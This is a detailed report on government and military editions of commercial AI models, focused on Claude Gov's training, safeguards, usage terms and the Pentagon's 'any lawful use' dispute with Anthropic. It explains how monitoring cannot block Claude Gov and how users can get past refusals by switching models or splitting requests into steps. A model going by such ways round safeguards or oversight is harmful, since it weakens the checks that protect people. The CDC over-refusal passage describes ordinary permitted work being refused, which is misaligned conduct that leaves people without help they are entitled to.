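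One of those platforms was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence from many sources and managing targets. A company whose model runs inside Maven can have a part in targeting even if the word doesn't appear in its own agreement with the department, because the user works in Palantir's software and Palantir's contract with the department covers the task. This may be the main reason the 2025 documents are a poor guide to operational use. Public reports don't show which contract covered the use of Claude in the Iran war, but it was more likely Palantir's, since so much of the military's use of Claude went through Palantir.

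The department has since replaced Claude in Maven. Michael told reporters in September 2026 that all Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago", and that about 90% of the department's classified use of Anthropic's models had ended. According to Vincent, he also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. Michael was a leading figure in the dispute with Anthropic, so his comparison of the models deserves some caution. His statement that ChatGPT and Grok now run in Maven is more reliable, and it means that OpenAI and xAI have taken Anthropic's place there.

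OpenAI's models might have reached Maven through Palantir, through OpenAI's amended 2025 agreement, which has covered classified networks since February, or through a separate 2026 deal. During 2026 the department signed deals for its classified networks with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* quotes the purpose as "decision superiority across all domains of warfare" and the permitted scope as "lawful operational use". That wording is as broad as that of the 2025 notices, but it no longer mentions enterprise uses.

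## The four companies' government editions and how they are delivered

A company can make a government edition by running its ordinary model on government-approved equipment, by changing that model's settings and terms, or by training a different model. Moving the model to approved equipment doesn't change what it refuses to do. New settings can change some answers, for example by adding standing instructions to every prompt. New training can change the model's behavior much more deeply. Product announcements rarely make clear which of these a company has done, because words such as "custom" and "tailored" could describe any of the three.

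### Ordinary models in a secure environment

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 for agencies to run in their own space on Microsoft's cloud. That June, OpenAI put its government business under one name and described ChatGPT Gov and ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organizations, as ways to use its "most capable models within secure and compliant environments", which is a promise about where the models run. Federal, state and local governments could all sign up, and the security approvals depended on the cloud an agency chose.

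Before Anthropic announced Claude Gov, agencies could use two of its public models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's cloud, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*. A commercial Claude model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The June 2025 approvals, for FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5, probably matter most for these ordinary versions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded them as approvals of Claude. They cover only unclassified information, whereas Anthropic restricts Claude Gov to people who work in classified environments. The product in the GSA's August 2025 agreement was named Claude Gov, but it may also have been an ordinary version. The Department of Veterans Affairs used the name "Claude for Government" when it suspended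 access in March 2026, and a veterans' hospital would have little use for a model confined to classified networks.

### Editions with other settings or terms

The three products on GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's AI portal, probably belong here, but the public record does not settle it.

Google began offering Gemini for Government to federal agencies through the GSA in August 2025. In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Lopez calls the Defense Department's edition a "special version of Gemini". The features the department advertised when the portal opened are additions around the model. One is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and inserts them into the prompt, and another checks answers against Google Search. Neither requires retraining the model. A version of Gemini on a classified network cut off from the internet would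 presumably have to do without live web search.

It is less clear whether ChatGPT Mil was trained specifically for the military. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) calls it a "custom version of ChatGPT" with safeguards "at the model and platform level". Safeguards in the model could mean new training for the military, or just the alignment training that ChatGPT already has for all users. Work on the version began in February 2026, and in June an OpenAI official expected a launch in early July, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). It launched on August 31. This timeline doesn't settle the question, because security approval alone could explain six months of work.

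Grok for Government launched on the portal the same day under the name Starshield AI. Starshield is the government business of SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Department of War listed customizable workspaces, "playbooks" that let staff save and reuse a way of doing a task, and reasoning modes called Auto, Fast and Expert. Options in xAI's public app have the same names as these modes, which suggests that the government edition is the same product, though a retrained model could also offer them.

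### Separately trained models

The evidence for separate training is strongest for Claude Gov. Anthropic called it a "custom set" of models, built on feedback from government customers and put through the same safety testing as its other models. The models refused less with classified material, as the next section explains, and were better at languages and dialects important to national security, defense and intelligence documents, and cybersecurity data. The language improvements suggest additional training, because a contract cannot improve a model's grasp of a dialect and standing instructions would not do much for it. Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether it had trained the models from scratch or, as seems far more likely, given a public Claude model additional training.

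OpenAI offered "custom models for national security" in June 2025 "on a limited basis", but named no model, customer or network. These may be the Mission Models in its contract papers. If so, the contract's reference to testing and refining them suggests that they differ from the public models in more than their hosting. xAI made a similar offer a month later. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reported that the company said it would start building models for national security and "critical science" that would run in classified environments. Military users of Palantir's Maven Smart System had Grok by September 2026, but that could be the ordinary version on a classified server.

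The table covers the products the companies have named or offered to government customers.

| Edition | First available | Eligible customers | Approval or network | Difference from the public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | In use by March 2025, announced in June | US national security agencies | Classified networks, including Top Secret | Almost certainly separate training |
| ChatGPT Gov | January 2025 | Federal, state and local agencies | Depends on the agency's cloud | Secure hosting |
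| OpenAI's custom models | Offered in June 2025 | National security agencies, on a limited basis | Not public | Probably separate training |
| ChatGPT Mil | August 31, 2026 | Defense Department staff | Impact Level 5, unclassified | Custom product, training unknown |
| Gemini for Government | August 2025, on GenAI.mil from December | Federal agencies, including the Defense Department | Impact Level 5 on GenAI.mil | Search and retrieval added, training unknown |
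| Grok for Government | July 2025, on GenAI.mil from August 31, 2026 | Federal, state, local and national security agencies | Impact Level 5 on GenAI.mil | Workspaces and playbooks, training unknown |

The Top Secret entry for Claude Gov comes from an unnamed person familiar with the product, who spoke to Nextgov/FCW. The versions of ChatGPT and Grok used for classified work in Maven need approval beyond Impact Level 5. The department has not explained how those versions relate to the ones on GenAI.mil.

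### How Claude reached classified users

Claude was the first of the four companies' models on the military's classified networks, as an Anthropic spokesperson pointed out in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Its usual route ran through defense contractors. The district court's account of how a new model gets approval, combined with press reports on Maven, gives roughly these steps:

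1. Anthropic trains a Claude Gov model and gives a copy to the department or to a main contractor.
2. The cloud provider and the department test the copy's security. They also give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to feedback.
3. The department approves the model for operational use.
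4. A contractor connects the model to its own software. Palantir did this in Maven, which runs on Amazon's cloud, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
5. An analyst works in the contractor's software, which passes requests to Claude and displays the answers.

Anthropic cannot patch a model in place, so each new version has to go through the whole sequence. A classified Claude could easily be older than the public version.

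The contractor delivers the model and also influences how it is used. When an analyst asks Maven about vehicles near a bridge, the software presumably adds intelligence reports and its own instructions to the prompt, which can affect whether the model refuses. Anthropic's usage policy also reached the military through contractors, since the court found that the companies running the platforms had agreed to it. When the department objected to the limits in 2026, it was partly objecting to terms that its own contractors had accepted.

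### Ask Sage, Advana and other routes

Besides Maven, the CDAO's July 2025 announcement named Ask Sage, a company whose software lets users choose among models from several makers. The Army had built a workspace on that software, and the CDAO opened the workspace to the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the defense secretary's office. The announcement also named Advana, the department's platform for analyzing its own data, including financial and logistics records.

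With Ask Sage, an employee picks a model and knows which company made it. In Advana and Maven, the model is a component of a larger system, and the system's operators choose it. Users may not know which company's model declined a request, or that the operators have replaced one model with another. In its announcement, the CDAO did not say which of the four award winners' models each platform used.

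Civilian agencies can also buy from the GSA's list of approved suppliers, which xAI joined in July 2025, or use the GSA's own AI platform, USAi. An agency can quickly cut off a model hosted on such a platform. On February 27, 2026, the day of President Trump's order against Anthropic, the GSA told agencies that USAi would suspend all the company's models immediately, whereas the Defense Department needed months to cut them off.

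### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil has a shorter delivery chain. The company installs its product in a government-approved cloud, the department approves it for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5, and staff log in to use it. OpenAI says that data from the portal stays in the government environment and is not used to train its public or commercial models.

The portal opened in December 2025 with only Gemini. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it in an email to the workforce, and Lopez quotes his instruction to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately". The department soon signed up xAI, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, and OpenAI announced its participation on February 9, 2026. Neither company's products went live until August 31, so announcements of new models on the portal are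 poor evidence of what staff can use at the time.

Officials named Claude in December 2025 as one of the models that would follow Gemini, according to Vincent. But talks with Anthropic broke down over the company's two remaining usage limits.

In its release on ChatGPT Mil, the Department of War calls the launch "the adoption phase of an enterprise partnership" that it had established with OpenAI in 2025. The CDAO award is the most likely candidate for that partnership, which would make ChatGPT Mil the closest thing to a finished product from any of the four agreements. But the release does not mention the award or any production contract, and "partnership" is not a legal term.

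ChatGPT Mil offers chat, file uploads, projects and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular task). The department suggested Grok for market research by purchasing staff and for managing supply chains. One defense official told Nextgov/FCW they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text.

Having several models in one place also makes each model's refusals less effective. Lopez presents the choice as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion", and someone whose request Gemini declines can paste it into Grok. Users can therefore do whatever the most permissive model on the portal allows, unless the department's own rules forbid it.

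### Moving classified work off Claude

On March 5, 2026, the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, or by about September 1. The order also covered defense contractors' work for the department. Some units complied at once. On March 20, a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the corps would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

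The department was still using Anthropic's products in the war in Iran after it had banned them. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to begin replacing them there. According to Scientific American, the process is slow because technicians have to remove the model from each system separately, and any replacement must pass security reviews before it can run on a classified network. An expert told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office in the Pentagon takes months. Users also have to adjust, because every model makes its own kinds of mistakes and people who have worked with Claude for months have learned to spot Claude's.

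The department also needed suppliers, and on May 1 it signed classified-network agreements with seven companies (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Under Secretary Emil Michael later said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its competitors. This is a sensible reason to buy several models, but it does not explain why Claude could not be one of them.

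The removal was uneven. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April, after the ban. In June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the agency had lost access to a version of it.

On September 10, with about a tenth of the classified work still to move, Michael told reporters that the department would finish by the end of the month. Vincent's article on his remarks uses "military-tuned" to describe the products on the unclassified GenAI.mil portal, not the models that replaced Claude, and none of the officials it quotes describes any special training. It is not publicly known whether the models that took over Claude's classified work were retrained, had different settings or were the ordinary versions on secure servers.

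On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the department's exclusion of Anthropic (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), so the department had no immediate reason to stop. Ten days later the BBC reported that the Pentagon was no longer using Anthropic's tools. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carries the story in Spanish, and its headline attributes the news to the BBC, not to an official announcement. A Korean account, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), adds that the department missed its late-August target because so many systems contained Claude.

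The BBC's report fits Michael's schedule, and no public report had contradicted it by early December 2026, so the move off Claude is probably complete, at least for the systems Michael described. Mythos may be an exception. In late August the district court noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on that model "in an array of sensitive contexts", and it is unclear whether any part of the NSA still has access to it.

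## How Claude Gov refuses less than the public Claude

The Defense Department has cancelled Anthropic's 2025 agreement, according to the company's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington. Claude Gov is the best-documented of the government editions because Anthropic had to describe it in court. It differs from the public Claude in its training, safeguards and usage policy, to different degrees.

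Most of the detail comes from the August 2026 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court treated its account of Claude Gov as undisputed, though it took nearly all of it from evidence Anthropic submitted. The department had used the model for about a year and had strong reason to contest a false description, so its failure to do so is some evidence that the account is accurate. It is weaker evidence about training, which Anthropic did before it handed the model over.

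### The refusals at the CDC

In 2025, the commercial Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a problem that government editions address. The district court said the refusals happened because the agency did not have a model tailored to government work.

The court did not describe the prompts, but questions about dangerous diseases are the most likely candidates. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the public rules for all Claude users, forbids work to make a biological agent spread more easily or resist medical treatment. A CDC scientist who asks whether a virus could escape a vaccine is asking about the same properties as someone who wants to build a weapon.

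Anthropic has reason to worry about such questions even when they come from experts. In September 2026 the company said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). A prompt that shows expertise is therefore poor evidence of a good purpose. The CDC had an advantage because Anthropic could establish who the customer was.

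Anthropic took a while to fix the problem for the agency. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael began a long email exchange in December 2025, and an email in that part of the court record describes the CDC issue as "now almost resolved". The court did not say what Anthropic changed. A reasonable guess is that it loosened its safeguards, because it can adjust those without training a new model.

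The government repeatedly cited the episode in the lawsuit, but the court found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had limited the model maliciously or carelessly, or that the agency disliked the solution. The refusals look like an ordinary result of giving a specialist agency a product designed for the general public.

### Training

When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it wrote that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". It went further in the complaint that opened its lawsuit in March 2026, describing Claude Gov as "less prone to refuse requests that would be prohibited in the civilian context". Its examples were handling classified documents, military operations and threat analysis.

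The announcement is about how the model handles classified material. There is some reason for a public model to treat a document marked Secret with caution, since a person who pastes one into a public chatbot may have stolen it. On a classified network every user has a clearance, so the same caution only hinders legitimate work. Anthropic could train a model to accept classified documents without making it more willing to help with tasks such as planning an attack.

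The complaint is about kinds of task, whether or not the material is classified. Suppose an officer preparing an exercise asks how to get a brigade across a defended river in an imaginary country. The complaint gives reason to expect fewer refusals from Claude Gov because the request concerns a military operation, but the announcement does not, since nothing in the prompt is classified.

Anthropic had different reasons for each wording. The announcement was for the general public, some of whom would dislike a Claude that readily helps to plan attacks. In the complaint, the company wanted to show a judge how far it had gone to accommodate the military. Its wording in the later appeal brief is between the two. There Anthropic wrote that Claude Gov has "different safety guardrails" from the standard models and gave the handling of classified material as an example, which suggests that other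 guardrails differ too.

The CDC episode also fits the broader claim better. The district court did not say how Claude Gov's training differs, but it blamed the agency's refusals on the lack of a tailored model. Public health questions are mostly unclassified, so if a tailored model would have answered them, its makers must have changed more than its reaction to secret documents, though some of those changes could have been to the safeguards. The broader claim is probably true, but it is a general statement by the company about its own product.

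The court papers show that Claude Gov had its own training. The complaint mentions a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude" for classified networks. According to the brief, Anthropic trained the Claude Gov models to handle classified material better than the standard versions, which may refuse to work with it. The company has not explained how it did this. One common method would be to collect requests that the public model wrongly declines, write good answers to them and train the model to imitate those answers. Anthropic says it used customer feedback, which would be a natural source of such requests.

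"Refuse less" describes a change in how often the model refuses. A language model samples its answer from a range of probable responses, so it can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, and training changes how likely a refusal is. Claude Gov might refuse a certain kind of request half as often as the public Claude, or almost never, and either would fit Anthropic's wording. The company has not published refusal rates for the two editions.

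Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as Anthropic's other models, but the results may have differed. Testers can give two models identical prompts, find that one answers more questions about military operations, and decide that this is acceptable for a military customer.

### Real-time safeguards

Safeguards on the commercial Claude can detect harmful activity and sometimes interrupt it. Anthropic warns in its public policy that a block does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule, which means the safeguards sometimes stop legitimate work.

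If the software's findings lead Anthropic's staff to suspect a violation, they can warn the user, slow down or limit the account, or close it. The company was able to act against the scientists in September 2026 only because it could see how they were using Claude.

Anthropic loosens these safeguards for some public customers through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, which users in those fields can apply to join. A security researcher with this access may run into fewer blocks than an ordinary subscriber, even though neither has a government edition. This access would also suit an agency like the CDC, although Anthropic has not said that the CDC used it.

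Claude Gov's safeguard only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. If the safeguard rates an analyst's prompt as extremely dangerous, the model still receives the prompt and responds as it would have without the safeguard.

The appeal brief states more broadly that once Claude is running on a partner's platform for military operations, Anthropic "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". A classifier sorts text into categories such as harmless and suspicious. A probe checks the model's internal calculations, rather than its text, for warning signs. The brief does not say whether a contractor or the department runs such tools.

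It is also unclear who reads the risk scores. They could help the department catch an employee who misuses the model, at least after the fact, but only if someone reviews them. The court mentioned scores only for prompts, so the software may not rate the answers. In that case, an innocent-looking question that produced a dangerous answer would get a low score.

The editions differ more clearly in their safeguards than in their training, where the difference is a matter of frequency. Anthropic's safeguards can block answers from the public Claude but not from Claude Gov. Users on classified systems may still have answers blocked, because a contractor such as Palantir could add its own filter, which would follow the contractor's or the department's rules and not necessarily Anthropic's.

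### The usage policy

Anthropic described its first usage-policy exceptions in 2024, when it made two models available to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud. The exceptions allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity so that diplomats had time to prevent it.

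The other restrictions stayed in place, including those on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a rating on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be. Anthropic would have to decide again before offering the same terms for a model with a higher rating.

The Defense Department started using Claude Gov in March 2025 under a usage policy with an addendum for government customers. According to the complaint, the addendum lets those customers analyze lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which the policy does not allow civilian users to do.

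By January 2026, the terms that the department's platform partners had accepted were much looser and also permitted offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. Collection means obtaining information, for example by intercepting messages, whereas analysis deals with information an agency already has. An offensive cyber operation can involve breaking into or disabling another country's computers, and in 2024 Anthropic had said it still prohibited malicious cyber operations. The court did not say when the terms changed or which kinds of collection they covered.

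Meanwhile, Anthropic made its public rules on hacking more explicit in August 2025 by adding a section that prohibits the malicious compromise of computers, networks and infrastructure. The company said that models' growing ability to act as agents created new risks of malware and large-scale abuse. Changes to both the public and military terms therefore widened the gap between them.

Some government customers did not get exceptions. In September 2025 Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* summarized a report by the news site Semafor that Anthropic's limits on surveillance were causing problems for the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The policy barred users from tracking a person's location or communications without consent and had fewer exceptions than competitors' policies. One administration official objected that Anthropic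 was making a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies do their work. Intelligence agencies could use Claude for national security at the time, but the policy still restricted domestic surveillance.

Anthropic's current public policy says it may adapt its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges that the contract's restrictions and the applicable safeguards are enough to limit the harm. On Claude Gov the safeguard can't limit anything by itself, so Anthropic must have relied mainly on the contract and the model's training.

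The military terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout. Other limits were probably also in force in January 2026. According to the appeal brief, the original terms prohibited those two uses "among other things". Anthropic offered to drop most of its other restrictions during negotiations that began in the fall of 2025, but they failed, so some of the older limits may have stayed in the contracts. It is unclear whether those included the 2024 restriction on the design or use of weapons.

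The dispute that followed was about these terms, not about answers that Claude Gov had refused to give. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the September opinion that upheld the exclusion of Claude, describes Anthropic as refusing to relax "contractual prohibitions". In February 2026 Anthropic had said that, to its knowledge, the two bans had not kept the armed forces from adopting and using its models. Anthropic's knowledge is limited because it cannot see what military users ask. The department could see this, however, and by Anthropic's account it had not complained about the limits before the negotiations.

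### Three requests compared

Three invented requests show how the layers combine. In the table, an answer is "known" if Anthropic or the district court has stated it, at least in general terms, and "inferred" if it is a judgment based on their statements and on how each layer works.

| Request | Layer | Public Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize a classified report | Training | May refuse (known) | Refuses less often (known) |
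| | Safeguards | Probably no block (inferred) | Score recorded, no block possible (known) |
| | Usage policy | Prohibited for civilians (known, from the complaint) | Allowed for lawfully collected foreign intelligence (known) |
| Plan an offensive cyber operation | Training | Probably refuses (inferred) | Probably refuses less often (inferred) |
| | Safeguards | Probably block it (inferred) | Score recorded, no block possible (known) |
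| | Usage policy | Prohibited (known) | Allowed by January 2026 (known) |
| Select targets without human oversight | Training | Probably refuses if the purpose is clear (inferred) | Unknown |
| | Safeguards | May block it (inferred) | Score recorded, no block possible (known) |
| | Usage policy | Prohibited (known) | Prohibited (known) |

The public policy in the table took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, while the military terms are from January 2026. This gap probably makes little difference to the results, because the complaint shows that the public policy already prohibited exploiting cyber vulnerabilities and designing weapons in March 2026.

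**Summarizing a classified report.** An intelligence analyst wants a one-page summary of a ten-page Secret report on troop movements near a border. She could not lawfully give the report to the public Claude, which is not approved for classified information. Anthropic acknowledges in its brief that the public Claude might refuse if someone did so anyway. The request probably would not trigger the safeguards, because a summary of troop movements has little in common with malware or a biological weapon.

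The public usage policy is less clear than the complaint suggests. It prohibits illegal activity and the misuse of confidential data, but it has no rule that mentions classified documents. Anthropic still included handling classified documents among the requests it prohibits for civilians.

With Claude Gov, the analyst's request is permitted as long as the report contains lawfully collected foreign intelligence. The model is also less likely to refuse, and no Anthropic safeguard can interfere. The evidence of a difference in training is strongest for this task, because the announcement, the complaint and the brief all mention it. She might still occasionally get a refusal and have to ask again.

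**Planning an offensive cyber operation.** A military cyber unit wants a plan for breaking into an enemy's air defense network and shutting it down before a raid. The public policy prohibits unauthorized access to other people's systems. Its exceptions for security testing require the owner's permission or the user's own equipment, so they would not apply here. Anthropic's real-time cyber safeguards would probably block an openly worded request even if the model would otherwise answer it. The company could also close the account.

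The contract permits the operation and the safeguard cannot stop it, so only the model's training could keep Claude Gov from helping. Two of Anthropic's statements in the complaint suggest that the model would often help. Anthropic says that Claude Gov is less prone to refuse requests about military operations, and it lists software projects for offensive cyber operations among Claude's defense uses. The announcement is weaker evidence, because Anthropic promised a better understanding of cybersecurity data "for intelligence analysis", and a model can be good at analyzing attacks without being willing to plan one.

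Of the three requests, this is the one for which Anthropic loosens its restrictions most. Anthropic prohibits it for the public and would probably block it, but permits it on Claude Gov and could not intervene there if it changed its mind. If Claude Gov refused, the unit could rephrase the request or break it into smaller technical steps without Anthropic finding out.

**Selecting targets without human oversight.** A program sends Claude a list of vehicles that drones have spotted, prompts it to choose which ones to strike, and passes the answer directly to the weapons. The public policy prohibits using Claude to develop or operate software for targeting, fire control or engagement. It separately prohibits targeting or tracking people without their consent, and lists "battlefield management" as an example. The public model would probably also refuse a request that described the whole system,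 and the safeguards might block it.

Claude Gov's usage policy prohibits this too, under the ban on lethal autonomous warfare. But its safeguard can only record a score, and no public information shows what the model itself would do. In the complaint, Anthropic says it did not develop Claude Gov for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, and that Claude "has not been trained or tested for that use". This is a warning about reliability, because a model that has not been trained for a task may still attempt it and do it badly, unless its makers have trained it to refuse.

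Training Claude Gov to refuse would not fully solve the problem, because the prompt may not show whether an officer will review the model's list before the weapons fire. That review happens after the model answers. If the program's designers leave it out of the prompt, Claude Gov receives the same text either way.

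## The "any lawful use" clause and the dispute with Anthropic

An "any lawful use" clause lets the Defense Department use a company's AI for anything the law permits, even if the company's usage policy forbids it. By early 2026 Anthropic had agreed to give up most of its restrictions on military use of Claude, but it would not sign this clause because doing so would have removed the last two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The department responded by shutting the company out of its systems. Two federal courts have since ruled on that response, one for Anthropic and one for the department.

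### What the clause replaces and what it leaves in force

A usage policy can forbid legal uses of a model. Suppose an intelligence agency lawfully buys phone location records on millions of Americans and uses a model to work out who meets whom. This would probably have counted as mass surveillance under Claude Gov's terms, and the agency would have broken its contract without breaking any law. An "any lawful use" clause would prohibit the analysis only if it were illegal.

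Statutes and the Constitution still apply. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act sets rules for intercepting communications for intelligence purposes. The law of war also applies, including when an officer uses a model to choose targets.

The department also has its own rules on autonomous weapons, in Directive 3000.09. The version in force during the dispute, from January 2023, requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them.

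These rules contain neither of the bans Anthropic wanted to keep. The directive does not prohibit a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, and the department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. Surveillance law mostly governs how agencies collect information and leaves them much freer to analyze what they already have or can buy. US agencies have bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant.

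The clause also affects who interprets the limits. A company can argue about what its own policy means. If the contract refers only to the law, the department's lawyers decide first whether a use is lawful, and a court might never review their decision if the program is classified. Unless the contract specifies the law as of a particular date, the limits can also loosen after signing if Congress amends a statute or the department amends its directive.

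### The memorandum of January 9, 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the clause a general requirement in a memorandum called *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. The heading of the relevant section includes "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured" within 180 days, or by about July 8.

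The wording seems to cover more than direct agreements with AI companies. A contract with Palantir for software that contains a language model could also be one "through which" the department procures AI services.

The department had demanded similar terms from Anthropic months earlier, so the memorandum turned a negotiating position into policy. The memorandum does not explain the haste that followed, since its deadline was more than four months after Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic expired.

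### The negotiation

The talks began in the fall of 2025 over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. It wanted a clause allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions, a much bigger concession than its earlier exceptions for intelligence agencies, but kept the two bans.

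From December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei wrote on January 15 that the company's proposals were based on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

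Anthropic's offer to allow exceptions to its bans seems to have backfired. According to Michael's court declaration, the company's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the department would have to call in real time to get an exception. He described this as an "approval role" in military decisions. The district court found no other evidence that Anthropic had sought such a role. Still, a commander can hardly wait for a software company to answer a call in the middle of an operation, and a flat ban might have alarmed the department less.

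The distrust grew when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. News reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to the use. The California record does not show whether the executive's concern was legal, moral, or only about whether Claude could do the job.

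Meanwhile, both sides argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on democracies' abuse of AI, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on February 12. Hegseth said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but he gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies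 that Claude is a danger to the military and the second implies that it is essential.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks the same day.

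Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter that day.

### The department's case

The department argues mainly that authority over the military belongs to the elected president and Congress, not to Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Even someone who likes Anthropic's values might worry about this, because if one supplier can decide which lawful operations get its software, so can the next, whose values could be worse.

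Anthropic accepts part of the argument. In his February 26 statement, Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Hegseth had said at the meeting that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. If that is true, "veto" is too strong a word for declining to sell a product for two purposes, because the government remains free to pursue them by other means.

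The argument about operational risk is harder to answer. The military depended on Claude in classified software and could not replace it quickly. Commanders need to know in advance what they may use a model for, and people can disagree about where "mass surveillance" or "lethal autonomous warfare" begins. The company might also add new limits. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer in the appeals case, told the judges in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

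Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, supports the department on this point. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of technology that military missions depend on, because the military then cannot be sure what capabilities it has.

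Anthropic's record gives some reason to doubt that new limits were coming. The two bans had been in the military terms from the start, and the company had been removing restrictions. The department had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance while the bans applied. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the bans on classified systems, although the department also claimed that the company might sabotage Claude or let it "drift". The military's dependence on one supplier was a separate problem, which the department could solve by buying from several companies.

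### Anthropic's case

Anthropic defended its ban on lethal autonomous warfare largely on grounds of reliability. Amodei told the department that Claude could not do the task reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. A mistaken strike cannot be undone, unlike a bad summary, which an analyst can correct. A model's maker may also know about rare failures that a customer's tests would miss.

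The department can reply that it is responsible for deciding whether a weapon is reliable enough. It tests each new Claude model before approving it, and it could find Claude unfit for autonomous weapons without promising Anthropic anything. The reliability argument also weakens as models improve, so by itself it supports a ban only until Claude passes a suitable test.

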